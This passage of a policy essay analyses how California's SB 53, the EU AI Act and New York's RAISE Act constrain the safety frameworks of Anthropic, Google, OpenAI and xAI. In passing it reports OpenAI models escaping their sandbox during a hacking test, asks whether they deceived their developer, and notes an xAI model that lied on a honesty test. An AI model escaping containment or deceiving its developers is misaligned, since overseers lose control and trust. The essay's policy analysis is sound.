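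Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, arguing that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition grew. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. This didn't contradict its endorsement, because Anthropic made the change openly and the law protects transparency rather than any particular promise. But it also meant that the law did not hold Anthropic to its best-known commitment.

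Gallagher describes no such division at Google, and judges the company by its Frontier Safety Framework, in which Google commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

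A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run further evaluations and found Deep Think safe to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

If the framework required Google only to do the evaluations, the spokesperson's second answer may be enough. The first answer is weak, because a rise of 53 percentage points looks like a material increase in performance regardless of the underlying model. SB 53 raises a similar question by requiring a public report for a "substantially modified" model. But it leaves each company to describe in its framework how it decides when a model counts as substantially modified, so a judge would again have to start with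 Google's wording.

### Europe and New York

In the European Union, the binding law is the AI Act. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of more detailed commitments, to help show that they comply with the Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code. A developer that adopted it would reassess its framework at least once a year, and whenever a material change could undermine the framework or the developer's adherence to it. The developer would also record updates in a changelog and send reports on its models to the EU's AI Office.

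The template also gives independent evaluators access to versions of a model with minimal safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The wording in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is much weaker, saying only that the company "may solicit" input from outside experts.

European regulators can also see more than the public. OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its European safety framework, which implies that a fuller text exists. An outsider who finds the summary vague can't tell whether the full version is clearer.

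Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, so it can ask what a passage means without first suing. The Act sets fines for developers of general-purpose models at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers are scheduled to begin in August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

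New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and Illinois's laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said it would allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A permanent office with expert staff could question a developer about a vague passage long before a disputed release. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it hasn't yet affected any of the disputes at these three companies.

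### Enforcement and amendments

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that California had sued any developer under SB 53, so no judge had decided how to interpret a framework. The state may be investigating in private. Its first annual summaries of safety incidents and employee complaints are due from January 2027, but they will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which company's reading was in dispute.

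Employees may be the Attorney General's best source of evidence. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation, and requires large developers to give them a way to report anonymously within the company. Someone who attended the meeting where a company chose its reading could tell the state things that outsiders can't learn from the published text.

The Hugging Face incident exposed a different gap in California's AI law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI had no duty to tell the state about the incident, because the law mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. It is not entirely clear that the exclusion applies, because it covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer and subvert its controls,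 and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the state would have to show that the models used deception against OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, defended it to KQED as strong, but *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that by September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake.

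On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaching another company's security and compromising its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

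Critics were suspicious because OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first AI safety bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's account of its support for the law "a little funny", though he welcomed the proposal itself. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established companies (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, warning the governor that start-ups often can't absorb the costs of regulation.

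SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which weakens the moat argument. The argument would be stronger if the new duties applied to smaller developers too. In any case, OpenAI's motives don't determine whether the proposal is good. The legislature would write the monitoring duty, so a company would have less room to interpret it than a promise it wrote itself. But the proposal wouldn't require anyone to check how companies interpret their frameworks, and by early December there was no public sign that legislators had adopted it.

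A more ambitious bill followed on 7 December. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker had introduced a bill to limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving developers can devote to AI that improves itself, and to require independent verification of monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package introduced that day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Independent verification would restore something like the audits that legislators removed from SB 53, which only Bonta, as Attorney General, can enforce.

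Congress could make much of this irrelevant, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. In March the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but didn't propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### Careful readings or vague policies?

Legal liability should make developers interpret their frameworks more carefully. A misleading statement is excusable only if it was reasonable, so a company's lawyers have reason to ask for the argument and evidence before anyone announces that a release complied. Because an honest misreading can still be a violation, it is safest to follow the stricter meaning of an ambiguous sentence. A developer that writes down its reasons in advance also creates a record that a court could later examine.

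But liability also gives developers a reason to promise less. If Larch promises that two outside laboratories will test every model, it breaks the law whenever it uses only one. If it promises "appropriate" testing, the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation. Manning worried that agencies would write vague rules so that they could choose the meaning later, and the risk of a fine gives developers under SB 53 another reason to be vague.

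Elon Musk's company xAI has shown how a precise safety rule can expose a developer to criticism. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, it set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule didn't cover coding models. Critics could spot the conflict immediately because xAI had published a numerical limit.

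The documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for the law are decent evidence that liability encourages vagueness, but not conclusive, because each company also wanted one document that would satisfy several governments, which favours general language. Keeping legal documents separate from voluntary policies also has an advantage. If every sentence of the Responsible Scaling Policy were enforceable, Anthropic might have removed its more ambitious commitments, and the public would have lost a standard to judge it by. According to Gallagher, the AI policy analyst Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to write the best ones.

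The fine itself is probably too small to have much effect on how carefully Larch reads its promises or how vaguely it writes them. If a precise promise gave Larch a 20% chance of one violation a year and a vague promise a 2% chance, the vague wording would save it at most $180,000 a year in expected fines. That is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, so Larch would probably worry more about the lawsuit and the publicity. Raising the maximum fine to $100 million would make Larch read its promises more carefully, but it would also make vague wording worth up to $18 million a year.

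A larger fine would therefore work better if the state also set a minimum level of detail for frameworks. The state could require each framework to name the safeguards that apply at each threshold, and still let the company choose them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail required in frameworks among the choices California has to make as it implements SB 53.
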